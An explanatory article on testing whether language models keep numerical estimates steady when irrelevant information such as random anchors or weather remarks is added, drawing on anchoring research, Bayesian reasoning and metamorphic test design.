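# Testing whether language models hold numerical estimates steady under irrelevant information

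## What the test asks, and where the idea comes from

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. People now ask these programs for numerical estimates, such as the chance of an event, the right price for a product, or a patient's risk. To find out how far to trust these estimates, researchers have borrowed a test from the psychology of human judgment. They ask a model for an estimate, ask again with irrelevant information added to the question, and check whether the estimate changes.

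A user asks a model for the probability that a bill before the Canadian parliament becomes law by 31 December, and the model gives 60 per cent. The user then starts a new conversation and asks the same question, word for word, after a remark that a slot machine has just stopped on 85. In a third conversation, the question follows a remark that it is raining in Lisbon. Neither remark is relevant to whether the bill will pass, so the probability should stay at 60 per cent unless there is some reason to treat the remark as a hint.

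The number that the model gives is its *estimate*. Here it is a probability, but it could also be a quantity such as a distance or a price. The question about the bill is an *item*, and a proper test has many items. The text added to an item is a *probe*, and the estimate for the same item without a probe is the *baseline*. The 85 is also an *anchor*, a number that appears before the estimate and may draw the estimate towards it. The rain contains no number, so it is a probe but not an anchor. The *shift* is the estimate with the probe minus the baseline. If adding the slot machine raises the estimate from 60 to 64 per cent, the shift is plus 4 percentage points. The sign gives the direction of the shift and the 4 gives its magnitude.

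One sampled answer to one prompt is a *run*. A single run provides very little information, because a model often gives different answers to an identical prompt. The model writes its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. When the number is due, the model might put 30 per cent on "60", 25 per cent on "65", 15 per cent on "55" and spread the rest more thinly, so twenty runs would produce a mixture of answers. Answers can vary more when models write out their reasoning first, since a different word early on can lead to a different argument and so to a different number.

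Some services let the user switch off the random draw, so that the software always picks the most probable token. That removes most of the variation, but often not all of it. The hardware may add up long sums in a slightly different order depending on what other work it is handling, which slightly changes the rounding and can change which token is picked when two are nearly tied. So a 60 followed by a 64 doesn't show that the mention of slot machines changed the estimate, because the model might have produced the same pair from the bare question. To detect a shift, a tester has to compare many runs with the probe against many runs without it.

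### Anchoring in people

The slot machine stands in for the wheel of fortune in an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of their subjects, but had rigged it to stop on 10 or 65. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

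Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the number in front of them, adjust away from it, and stop too early. The starting number can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. In one experiment, they gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Later psychologists proposed other explanations, for instance that considering an anchor brings to mind reasons why the answer might be near it.

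Comparing the effect of anchors across different questions requires anchors that are equally extreme for each. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) asked one group, the calibration group, to estimate a set of uncertain quantities without anchors. They used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors for everyone else. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles, and the median estimates were 300 and 1,500. The estimates were therefore 1,200 miles apart, about 62 per cent of the 1,930 miles between the anchors. This ratio is the *anchoring index*, which is 0 when the anchors have no effect and 1 when people copy them. Across all their questions, the index was about 0.49. The same calculation gives 0.36 for the wheel of fortune experiment.

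Other researchers who repeated these questions also found the effect, although the gaps tended to be smaller. In the original study, the typical estimates of the height of Mount Everest (29,000 feet) were 8,000 feet after a low anchor and 42,550 after a high one. In a later replication they were 11,800 and 34,500, which is still a very large difference.

All these subjects, however, had to compare the anchor with the answer before they estimated anything. The remark about the slot machine requires no such comparison, so it more closely resembles a weaker and more disputed effect in humans. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, called this effect basic anchoring. It occurs when an uninformative number influences people's estimates even though nobody has asked them to consider it as a possible answer.

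In their first study, 116 students drew a "random" number from a bag, which for everyone in the anchoring conditions was 1,930. Some compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others with the number of physicians in the local phone book. All of them then estimated the number of countries, which was 159 at the time. Among students who knew little about the subject, the number raised estimates after either comparison. Expressed as correlations, where 0.1 is small and 0.5 is large, the effects were 0.37 for the comparison with countries and 0.25 for the comparison with physicians, but the difference between them was not statistically reliable. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable showed no anchoring.

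A second study, with 549 students, varied how much attention people paid to the number. Each anchored student copied down an identification number between 1928 and 1935 and later estimated how many physicians the phone book listed. The effect was small (0.16) for students who only had to check the colour of the ink, 0.29 for those who checked whether the number exceeded 1920 or 1940, and 0.48 for those who compared it with the number of physicians. Students' own reports were a poor guide to whether they had been anchored. Most of the anchored students, 79 per cent, said the number had not influenced them, but those same students guessed 322 physicians on average, against 221 in the control group.

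The effect had limits even in these experiments. When Wilson and colleagues had students copy out five pages of numbers around 4,500, the students gave higher estimates of how many fellow students would get cancer. Copying one page made no detectable difference, and copying five pages did not change their answers to later questions.

Later researchers extended the idea to numbers that merely happen to be in the surroundings, but those findings have mostly failed to replicate. In the stock example, diners would supposedly pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, ran three studies of this kind on price estimates. They found no statistically significant effect of the incidental numbers, but a robust effect when they used the standard procedure with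 its explicit comparison. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an open-science atlas of replications, lists another failure from 2018, in which a multi-laboratory project by Klein and colleagues measured an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original experiment. Replication Index, a blog on the credibility of psychological research, attributes much of the earlier support to publication bias and judges the true effect to be very small or zero.

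These failures make it unsafe to assume that any stray number will shift people's estimates, though they do not directly overturn the 1996 results, since Wilson's students at least had to copy the number down. It may also matter whether people can see that the number is random. Dan Ariely asked people whether they would buy wine or chocolate at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and those with high digits then bid 60 to 120 per cent more than those with low ones. A few later experimenters drew the number by die roll or with a spreadsheet's random function, so that nobody could take it for a hint, and found no such effect.

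Experiments are needed to show how any of this carries over to a language model. A diner may never notice the name of the restaurant, but a model processes every token of its prompt, including the 85. The number could therefore affect the estimate, though we can't tell from this alone how much weight it gets.

### The weather

The idea of mentioning rain in Lisbon comes from a different study. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) had interviewers ask 84 people, on sunny or rainy days, how satisfied they were with their lives. Schwarz and Clore recalled in *Mood as Information* (2003) that the interviewers telephoned students at the University of Illinois and pretended to be calling from out of town. Students reported more satisfaction on sunny days than on rainy ones, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer began by asking in passing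 about the local weather.

Schwarz and Clore concluded that people treat their current mood as evidence about their lives, and stop once they notice that the mood has another source. In a supporting laboratory experiment with 61 undergraduates, recalling a sad event lowered the students' judgments of their lives, except when the experimenters had led them to blame their low mood on the small soundproofed room they were sitting in.

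The weather result became one of the best-known findings in social psychology, but later studies have not found an effect as large. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, pointed out that the original gap was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. That is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points that other research has found between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in it. Feddersen and colleagues found an effect of basically zero in 90,000 observations from an Australian household survey. Lucas and Lawless found no effect in a sample of a million Americans, even on days when sunshine was unusual for the season. Replication Index also reports that Yap and colleagues failed to replicate the original study's key finding in 2017.

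Some large surveys do detect an effect. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, in *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, report a statistically significant effect in two Canadian health surveys. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, describes a study of nearly 30,000 people in China who rated their lives slightly higher on sunnier days. Most of this evidence is compatible with a small real effect, but not with one larger than the gap in life satisfaction between marriage and bereavement. Schwarz has objected that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood, which the large surveys did not measure, and Simonsohn grants that the theory could be right even if the weather hardly matters.

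The analogy with language models is looser here than it is for anchors. Unlike a forecast of what will happen to a bill, a rating of one's own life can't be checked against a correct value. Also, the students in Illinois were experiencing the rain itself, and mentioning it made the effect go away, whereas a model's only exposure to the rain is the mention of it. If a sentence about the weather moved a model's estimate, the 1983 study would not readily explain why.

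### Who relies on the estimates

Organisations already delegate many judgments to language models. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) lists triaging clinical cases, selecting job candidates and setting prices as examples. In its pricing experiments, confident and well-argued recommendations could still be highly sensitive to ordinary conversational pressure. Such pressure differs from irrelevant information, such as a mention of a slot machine, but the practical problem is similar because readers can't tell from a polished justification that a different wording would have changed the number.

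Real prompts often contain irrelevant numbers. An analyst who wants a forecast may paste in a news article with a dozen unrelated percentages. A shop's pricing request may include an order number. When a teacher has a model grade a stack of essays in one conversation, the earlier grades are still in the context when the model grades the next essay. If such numbers bias the model's estimates, they push them in a particular direction, so averaging repeated answers to the same prompt will not remove the error. The user is also unlikely to notice it, because they see only one answer and have no estimate made without the irrelevant numbers to compare it with.

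The harm an irrelevant anchor does depends on how the estimate is used. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that irrelevant anchors had large effects on the risks that doctors and patients estimated, and that making the doctors accountable for their judgments did not help. Yet people chose the same treatments after a high anchor as after a low one. Doctors can consider more than their numerical estimate when choosing a treatment, but a program that sends every patient above a 10 per cent risk for further tests uses only the estimate. Shifting that estimate from 9 to 11 per cent changes whether the patient is sent for tests.

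## Why irrelevant information should not move an estimate, and when it may

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new information, shows why a slot machine should not affect a forecast. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 60 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

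Let H be the hypothesis that the Canadian bill becomes law, E the new information, and K everything the forecaster already knows. P(H|E,K) is then the probability of H given E and K, and the rule is:

P(H|E,K) / P(not H|E,K) = [P(H|K) / P(not H|K)] × [P(E|H,K) / P(E|not H,K)]

The left side is the odds after the new information. The first bracket contains the odds before it. The second contains the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the information if the bill were going to pass, divided by its probability if the bill were going to fail.

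Suppose a committee has approved the bill, and approval is three times as common among bills that later pass as among bills that later fail. The odds of passage rise from 1.5 to 4.5, and the probability rises from 60 to 82 per cent. The slot machine stops on 85 equally often whether the bill will pass or fail, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 1.5, and the probability stays at 60 per cent.

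Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each new piece of evidence adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the *log-odds*, log(p/(1−p)). Irrelevant information has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds log 1, which is zero.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find the likelihood ratio that a shift implies. A forecaster who goes from 60 to 64 per cent on hearing about the slot machine is behaving as if the machine were 1.19 times as likely to stop on 85 when the bill is going to pass as when it is not. Going from 1 to 5 per cent is also a shift of 4 points, but justifying it would take a likelihood ratio of 5.2.

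Information is irrelevant to an estimate of a quantity, such as the length of a river, if it is equally probable whatever the true length is. Learning it doesn't change the probability of any possible length, so the best estimate stays the same.

### Irrelevant to what, and given what

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), a study of how language models respond to evidence, states the condition formally. In the notation used above, E is irrelevant to H if and only if P(H|E,K) = P(H|K). Whether a sentence is irrelevant therefore depends on both H and K. Rain in Lisbon is irrelevant to the result of a chess game in Toronto but relevant to how much electricity Lisbon will use this evening.

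Relevance also depends on the background information, K, which is easier to overlook. It rains in Lisbon much more often in late autumn than in summer. If the prompt doesn't give today's date, a model could treat rain there as weak evidence that the year is nearly over, and therefore that the bill has little time left before its deadline of 31 December. If the prompt gives the date, the rain adds nothing. Background information can also make an otherwise irrelevant fact relevant. When two fair coins are tossed, seeing the first doesn't help in guessing the second. But if a bell rings only when the coins match, and it has just rung, then the result of the first coin determines what the second must be.

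Nobody can list everything a language model has absorbed in training, so a tester can't prove that a remark is irrelevant given the model's K. But the tester can choose remarks that would be irrelevant given almost any reasonable background knowledge, and put facts such as the date in every version of the prompt. The remarks can also be very slightly relevant, because a likelihood ratio of 1.02 would justify a shift only from 60 to about 60.5 per cent, a difference hardly anyone would care about.

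### A standard for distributions of answers

Bayes' rule gives one number, whereas a language model gives different numbers on different runs. The standard therefore has to apply to the distribution of the model's answers, which should be the same whether or not the prompt mentions the slot machine.

A single pair of runs cannot show whether a model meets this standard. Two answers of 60 may come from very different distributions if 60 is common in both.

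Comparing averages is better, but it can still miss a probe's effect. Suppose the baseline answers lie between 55 and 65 per cent and average 60, and that with the probe half of the answers are 40 and half are 80. The average is still 60, but anyone who asks only once gets a much less dependable number. Averaging over items can hide just as much, since a probe that raises the estimates for half of the items by 10 points and lowers the rest by 10 has an average shift of zero.

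Variation between runs of the bare question is also a fault, because a perfect forecaster would give the same answer every time. But it is a separate fault, because it would occur without any probe.

### What a shift costs

Shifts make forecasts less accurate even when they average out to zero. The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

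Let q be the original forecast, y the outcome and d the shift. The squared error after the shift is:

(q + d − y)² = (q − y)² + 2d(q − y) + d²

If d averages zero and is independent of both the outcome and the original error, the middle term averages to zero over many forecasts, leaving the original squared error plus the average of d². Random shifts of 10 percentage points in either direction therefore add 0.1², or 0.01, to the Brier score. Shifts of 20 points add 0.04, and shifts of 2 points add only 0.0004, so the case for steadiness is strong for large shifts and weak for very small ones.

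Real anchors don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, because how far an anchor pulls an estimate depends on the original estimate. In a simple model, the new estimate is (1 − w)q + wa, where q is the original estimate, a is the anchor and w is the anchoring index. Random anchors then pull every estimate towards the average anchor and add noise whose variance is w² times the variance of the anchors.

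The pull of irrelevant anchors can improve accuracy. If a model is overconfident and the average anchor is 50 per cent, the anchors will pull its forecasts towards the middle and so correct some of the overconfidence. But a developer could get the same benefit by moving every forecast towards the middle by a fixed proportion, without the noise that comes from varying the anchor. If anchors are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent and the anchoring index is 0.36, the value from the wheel of fortune experiment, that noise alone adds about 0.011 to the Brier score.

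If irrelevant information moves a model's estimate, whoever words the prompt can also steer it. Suppose a firm buys and sells a ticket that pays one dollar if the bill passes, at whatever price a model sets. A customer asks the bare question and buys a ticket at 60 cents. He then asks again, mentions that a slot machine stopped on 85, and sells the ticket back at 64. He has made 4 cents whatever happens to the bill. Checking his statements for falsehoods would not protect the firm, because he hasn't lied. Random shifts tend to cancel over many customers, but these won't, because each customer picks the direction that suits him.

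### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, both publish documents on how they want their models to behave. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the instruction closest to this standard is to uphold fairness by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". This rule has the highest rank, so neither developers nor users can override it.

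The accompanying example resembles a small version of the test. A user asks the model to score a proof of the Pythagorean theorem from 1 to 5 and says the student is named Mike, and the model answers 5. When the same proof comes from a student named Maria, OpenAI counts a 5 as compliant and a 4.5 as a violation. This is stricter than the standard for distributions, because a single 4.5 could be due to random sampling, though Maria could still fairly object to the lower score.

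Another rule concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI wants the facts in an answer to an objective question to stay the same however the user phrases the question. This part of the document is mainly about users who state their own opinion, whereas a slot machine's result doesn't express one.

OpenAI instructs its models not to express uncertainty in percentages unless asked, so a test prompt has to request a number. It also tells them to prefer round numbers for uncertain quantities, and rounding can hide or exaggerate a shift in the estimate. If a model rounds to the nearest ten, a shift from 60 to 64 doesn't show, and a shift from 64 to 66 looks like a shift of ten.

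These passages come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list further revisions in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes don't list a change to the fairness rule, but they mention small edits without describing them. The models also don't always follow the rules. OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the document 87 per cent of the time overall, compared with 72 per cent for the older GPT-4o. Neither figure is specific to irrelevant details.

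Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it wrote for the model, to have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning" and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This implies that irrelevant information shouldn't move Claude's estimates, because a number that changes with a slot machine's output isn't based on evidence. That requirement is an inference from the constitution, whereas OpenAI's example of the two students is almost the same as the test.

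### When a number in the question is a hint

People rarely mention numbers for no reason. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners interpret what a speaker says by assuming it is relevant to the conversation. If someone asks whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, it's natural to suppose they chose 2,000 because it is a sensible figure to compare with. Their choice is then evidence, and it is correct to move an estimate towards 2,000, because a questioner who knows something about rivers is more likely to choose that figure if the true length is somewhere near it.

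This is a good objection to many classic anchoring experiments, and it applies to language models at least as much as to people. Developers want models to infer what users leave unstated. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to give more weight to reliable sources than to unreliable ones. A model that ignored every number whose purpose the user hadn't explained would be a poor assistant.

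The objection is much weaker when the prompt makes clear that the number came from a random device. Mentioning a slot machine just before asking about a bill is odd, so the user might still be hinting at something, but we can calculate how likely a hint would have to be to justify a given shift. Suppose the 85 has a likelihood ratio of 3 if it is a hint and 1 if it is not. A 5 per cent chance of a hint then gives an overall ratio of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.1, which raises the probability from 60 to about 62 per cent. Raising it to 70 per cent would require about a 28 per cent chance of a hint, which seems far too high for a slot machine.

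A shift after the remark about rain is harder still to excuse. Even if the user meant the rain to be relevant, nothing in the remark indicates whether the bill has become more or less likely to pass.

### Invented quantities

Some questions have no answer that a model could know. If a user makes up a river, asks whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles, and then asks for its length, the 2,000 is the only specific information available, so it would be strange to call a model biased for using it.

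In a simple case, Bayes' rule gives the exact weight a forecaster should put on the number. Let s be the forecaster's uncertainty about the length before seeing the number, and t the typical error of the number as a hint, both expressed as standard deviations. If both follow a normal distribution, the best estimate puts a weight of s²/(s² + t²) on the hint and the rest on the forecaster's prior estimate. For a familiar river such as the Mississippi, s might be 100 miles and t 500, which gives a weight of about 4 per cent. For an invented river, s might be 2,000 miles, which raises the weight to 94 per cent. This weight is also the anchoring index that an ideal forecaster would show, so an index of 0.94 would be correct for the invented river but a serious error for the Mississippi.

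The objection does not apply to a number known to be random. A number from a slot machine carries no information about any river, so in the formula t is infinite and the number's weight is zero, however large s is. A forecaster who knows nothing about the river should give a vague answer, and has no reason to prefer one near 85. Invented quantities can therefore still be used in a test if the prompt states that the number is random. Without that statement, experiments that use them mainly measure how readily a model takes a hint.

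An invented river has no true length, so the argument from squared error doesn't apply to it, and the best reply may be that no such river exists. OpenAI added guidance on false or unsupported premises to its rules in August 2026, so a model that declines to give a number may be doing what its developer wants.

### Stopping early to save effort

Another defence holds that some anchoring is sensible even when the anchor is uninformative. Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues (2018) made this case for people in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*. In their model, the mind starts from the anchor and makes a series of small random adjustments, tending to keep those that lead to more plausible values. With enough adjustments, the anchor's influence fades. But each adjustment takes time, and later ones remove less error, so at some point another adjustment is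 no longer worth the time.

Suppose the anchor is 40 points too high and each adjustment removes a fifth of the remaining error. The first removes 8 points, the second 6.4, the seventh about 2.1 and the eighth 1.7. If an adjustment is worth the effort only when it removes at least 2 points of error, it is best to stop after the seventh, with an error of about 8 points left. Someone who stops there is anchored, but is also making the best use of limited time.

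The argument explains why a biased estimate could be worth accepting to save effort, but the estimate is still biased. The person who relies on it is the one affected by the error, and usually doesn't know that the estimator saved effort. The argument also assumes that the estimate starts from the anchor. That is reasonable when someone has just had to compare the anchor with the answer, but a model that can answer the question without the anchor already has a better starting point than a number from a slot machine.

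It's also unclear what effort a language model would be saving. A standard model performs roughly the same amount of computation for each token, whether the estimate is easy or hard. A model that writes out its reasoning first can do more computation by writing more. If anchoring comes from stopping early, longer reasoning should reduce it. If it doesn't, this defence fails for that model.

### Whether the number expresses a belief

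Bayes' rule governs degrees of belief, and it isn't obvious that a language model has any. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers report a model's confidence, they generally mean it literally, as a claim about the model's degrees of belief. They find it plausible that models have degrees of belief but consider the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have them, Keeling and Street argue, the methods for measuring them may not track the truth, so the reports could be generally false.

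They distinguish three such methods. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and accept its answer of, say, 75 per cent. The researcher can also ask a hundred times who directed the film, and infer a confidence of 95 per cent if the model names Fincher 95 times. The third method is to ask whether it is true or false that Fincher directed the film, and measure the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". The three methods may disagree. If an anchor changed the stated percentage but not how often the model named Fincher, it would be hard to say whether the model's confidence had changed.

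In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) look for cases in which a stated probability could not be the belief of any rational agent, so they don't have to decide what a model really believes. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and then, in a separate conversation, ask it to make a diagnostic decision about the same patient. If the model bases its decisions on that probability, then among patients with the same stated probability, the decisions should not help predict who is ill.

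Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. The model decides to treat 40 of the patients. If 20 of those 40 are ill, but only 10 of the other 60, then its decisions reflect information that is missing from the stated 30 per cent. A rational agent that believed each patient had a 30 per cent chance of being ill would not produce this pattern, whatever its preferences, as long as any randomness in its choices was unrelated to who was ill. Passing this check proves much less than failing it because, as Yamin and colleagues point out, a model that reported random probabilities and took random actions would also pass.

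These doubts limit what a shift can show about a model's inner state, but most of the case for steadiness still holds. The squared-error argument applies whenever someone uses the number as a forecast, and the customer with his ticket makes his 4 cents whether or not the model believes anything. Keeling and Street themselves accept that if the aim is only to get well-calibrated probabilities from a model, it doesn't matter whether those probabilities reflect underlying beliefs. Bayes' rule then describes how a good forecast should behave, whatever the model's psychology.

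The doubts do affect how to describe a result. If the slot machine raises the stated probability from 60 to 64 per cent, we know that the answer depends on something it shouldn't, but not that the model has become more confident in the bill. The model's decisions might stay the same, as the treatment choices did in Brewer and colleagues' study of doctors and patients. Its decisions might also change when the stated number doesn't, and a test of stated numbers alone would miss that.

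### What a steady estimate leaves open

A model can hold its estimates steady and still be badly wrong. If it gives the bill a 5 per cent chance of passing every time, with or without the slot machine, and bills in that position usually pass, it meets the standard but its forecasts are far too low. Kim and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a separate requirement, under which probabilities should match how often the events happen.

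A model that ignores all new information would pass a test that used only irrelevant remarks. If it answers 50 per cent to every question, its estimate won't shift after an irrelevant remark, but it won't shift after a decisive vote in parliament either. The irrelevance condition therefore needs the confirmation condition alongside it, which in Kim and colleagues' definition is that E confirms H if and only if P(H|E,K) > P(H|K). Only experiments can establish how well models respond to real evidence, and a test of steadiness needs at least one relevant probe, such as news of that vote, to rule out a model that ignores everything. Developers face a similar problem in practice, because a filter that deleted every number from the prompt would remove the vote count as well as the slot machine's irrelevant 85.

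## How to build a test: probes, controls and questions

The method comes from software testing, where engineers call it metamorphic testing. Testers often have to check a program whose correct output nobody knows, such as a route planner for a large city. They can still check how its outputs relate to one another. For instance, closing a road should never make the shortest route shorter.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language software in a framework called CheckList. In an *invariance test*, the tester changes the input in a way that should not matter and expects the same output. In a *directional expectation test*, the change should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Many of the paper's examples test programs that classify tweets about airlines as positive, negative or neutral. Replacing Cuba with Canada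 should not change the classification, and adding "You are lame" should not make it more positive. Neither test requires knowing the right label for any tweet.

Commercial programs often failed these tests. Google's program changed its classification in 20.8 per cent of the tests that switched locations, and rated tweets as more positive in 34.6 per cent of the tests that added a negative phrase. The test closest to an irrelevant probe added a randomly generated web address or user name, which changed between 7.4 and 24.8 per cent of classifications, depending on the program.

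Probes that add irrelevant information test whether the estimate stays the same, and probes that add relevant information test whether it moves in the right direction. CheckList counts any changed label as a failure when the label should stay the same, but that rule won't work for a language model whose numerical estimates vary from run to run even when nothing is added to the prompt.

### A complete test on one question

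The Canadian bill can serve as the item. The prompt begins with the facts: "Today is 5 October 2026. The Canadian House of Commons gave the bill below its second reading on 12 May, and a committee is now studying it." A summary of the bill follows, then a gap for the probe, then the question: "What is the probability that this bill becomes law by 31 December 2026? End your answer with a line that contains only a number from 0 to 100 and a percent sign."

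Suppose the baseline is again 60 per cent. Every run starts a new conversation, and only the text in the gap changes.

| Condition | Text in the gap | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (nothing) | The estimate without a probe |
| Identical repeat | (nothing, in a second batch of runs) | How far two batches differ by chance |
| Low random number | A slot machine has just stopped on 35. Its result is random. | Whether a low number pulls the estimate down |
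| High random number | A slot machine has just stopped on 85. Its result is random. | Whether a high number pulls it up |
| Low number from a reliable source | A forecasting service with a good record has just put the probability at 35 per cent. | Whether the source of a low number matters |
| High number from a reliable source | A forecasting service with a good record has just put the probability at 85 per cent. | Whether the source of a high number matters |
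| Weather | It is raining in Lisbon. | Whether an unrelated sentence is enough to cause a shift |
| Neutral token | A slot machine has just stopped on XX. Its result is random. | Whether the slot machine matters without its number |
| Restated facts | The bill had its second reading on 12 May, and a committee is now studying it. | Whether the model counts the same fact twice |
| Evidence for | The committee approved the bill yesterday. | Whether the model responds to good news |
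| Evidence against | The committee postponed its vote on the bill yesterday and has not set a new date. | Whether the model responds to bad news |

The identical repeat is worth running even though it adds no text, because two batches of runs with the same prompt rarely have exactly the same average. The difference between their averages is the *noise floor*, and a shift of about that size could easily be chance.

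The order of the runs matters too. If a tester collects the baseline on Monday and the slot-machine runs on Friday, and the provider updates the model in between, the update will look like an effect of the slot machine. Running all the conditions in shuffled order prevents this. Jhang (2026) does so within each session in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*.

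A shift after the 85 could come from the number, the mention of gambling, or simply the presence of another sentence. The neutral token isolates the number's effect by replacing the number and keeping the rest of the sentence. If the estimate is 64 with the 85 and 60 with the XX, the number made the difference. An estimate of 64 with both means the shift came from the rest of the sentence. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) replace the number in their slot-machine prompts with a string of Xs of the same token length, which also keeps the prompt length constant.

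XX isn't perfectly neutral, since a slot machine that stops on XX is a little strange. Comparing the 35 with the 85 avoids this problem because those prompts differ only in the number. Anchoring should lower the estimate after the 35 and raise it after the 85. If both raise it to 64, something other than the size of the number is responsible.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take similar care in *CogBias*, a study of what happens inside models. They compare prompts that encourage a mental shortcut with prompts that warn against it, and give both the same structure. If the structures differed, they might detect only that one prompt contained an extra instruction.

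The weather sentence contains no number and has nothing to do with gambling or politics. If adding it shifted the estimate, that would suggest that almost any added text can do so. A full test needs a varied set of irrelevant sentences, though, because one sentence about rain can't represent them all.

The restated facts are irrelevant for a different reason. The prompt already contains them, so in Bayes' rule they are part of K and repeating them has a likelihood ratio of 1. But people repeat things for emphasis, and a model might reasonably treat the repetition as a sign that the second reading deserves more weight. A small shift is therefore easier to excuse here than after the mention of rain.

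An 85 from the forecasting service should move the model's estimate, though it's hard to say by how much. It is therefore useful to compare its effect with that of an 85 from the slot machine. If the estimate is 64 in both cases, the model is using the number without regard to its source. If neither 85 moves the estimate, the model may be ignoring all such numbers, so its steadiness after the slot machine's number would show little about its judgment.

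The committee's decisions are the *positive controls*, relevant probes that should move the estimate in a known direction. A test needs one in each direction, because a model that raised its estimate after any added text would pass a test with only good news. The controls also shouldn't be too strong. News that the bill had already become law would move almost any model that read the prompt, so it would show very little. Committee approval, with the likelihood ratio of 3 assumed earlier, should raise the estimate from 60 to about 82 per cent. Even weaker evidence would help show whether the model can respond to small differences.

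### Wording, distance and placement

The sentence "Its result is random" makes it hard to defend a shift in the model's estimate as a response to a hint. It also comes close to telling the model to ignore the number. Users rarely give such a warning, so a model could pass this test and still be unreliable in ordinary use. Testers who care about ordinary use should add conditions in which the prompt doesn't say the number is random, such as a pricing request that includes an order number. Some of the shift in those conditions may be a sensible response to a possible hint, and the condition that declares the number random gives an idea of how much is not.

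If the prompt says a number is random, it should be. Language models are a poor source of random anchors because they favour certain numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports tests of models trained to follow instructions, in 33 combinations of model and condition. When the models were asked for a number from 1 to 10, the most common answer was 7 in 28 of the 33 combinations. For numbers from 1 to 100, the top answer was most often 42. A random number generator avoids this problem, and if the test needs a high anchor, the tester can still draw one at random from between 80 and 90.

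A bigger choice is whether the model must compare the number with the answer before giving an estimate. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) use both procedures in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. In one, they ask whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and after the model replies, they ask for the number. In the other, they mention that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then ask how much a pelican weighs in kilograms. The comparison presents 2,500 as a possible answer and leaves the model's own "higher" or "lower" in the conversation when it estimates, while the mention of the slot machine does neither. A tester should report the two procedures separately, as psychologists do with standard and basic anchoring.

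The comparison also complicates the control. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests anchoring with a prompt that tells the model to evaluate the quantity relative to a number first, but the control prompt leaves this step out. A difference between the answers could therefore come from the number or from the extra task. A safer test would require the comparison with both a low and a high anchor and measure the gap between the estimates. The paper's test also takes answers on an 11-point percentage scale, which is too coarse to show a shift from 60 to 64 reliably.

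The tester then chooses how far the anchor should be from the baseline. If the anchor is 62 and the baseline is 60, a model that copies the anchor exactly shifts by only 2 points, which may be impossible to tell from noise. An extreme anchor leaves more room for a shift but may be too implausible to affect the model's answer. For quantities with known true values, the tester can set anchors at a fixed ratio to the truth. Jhang uses 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5.

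For probabilities, the tester can set anchors by multiplying and dividing the baseline odds by a fixed factor. With a factor of four, a baseline of 5 per cent gives anchors of about 17 and 1.3 per cent, and a baseline of 60 per cent gives about 86 and 27 per cent. Multiplying the probability itself can give impossible values, since 1.5 times 80 per cent is 120 per cent. Fixed distances in percentage points fail near the ends of the scale, where a baseline of 5 per cent leaves no room for an anchor 25 points lower. Several distances are better than one, because a single distance can't show whether a model's estimates hold steady under all anchors or only under absurd ones.

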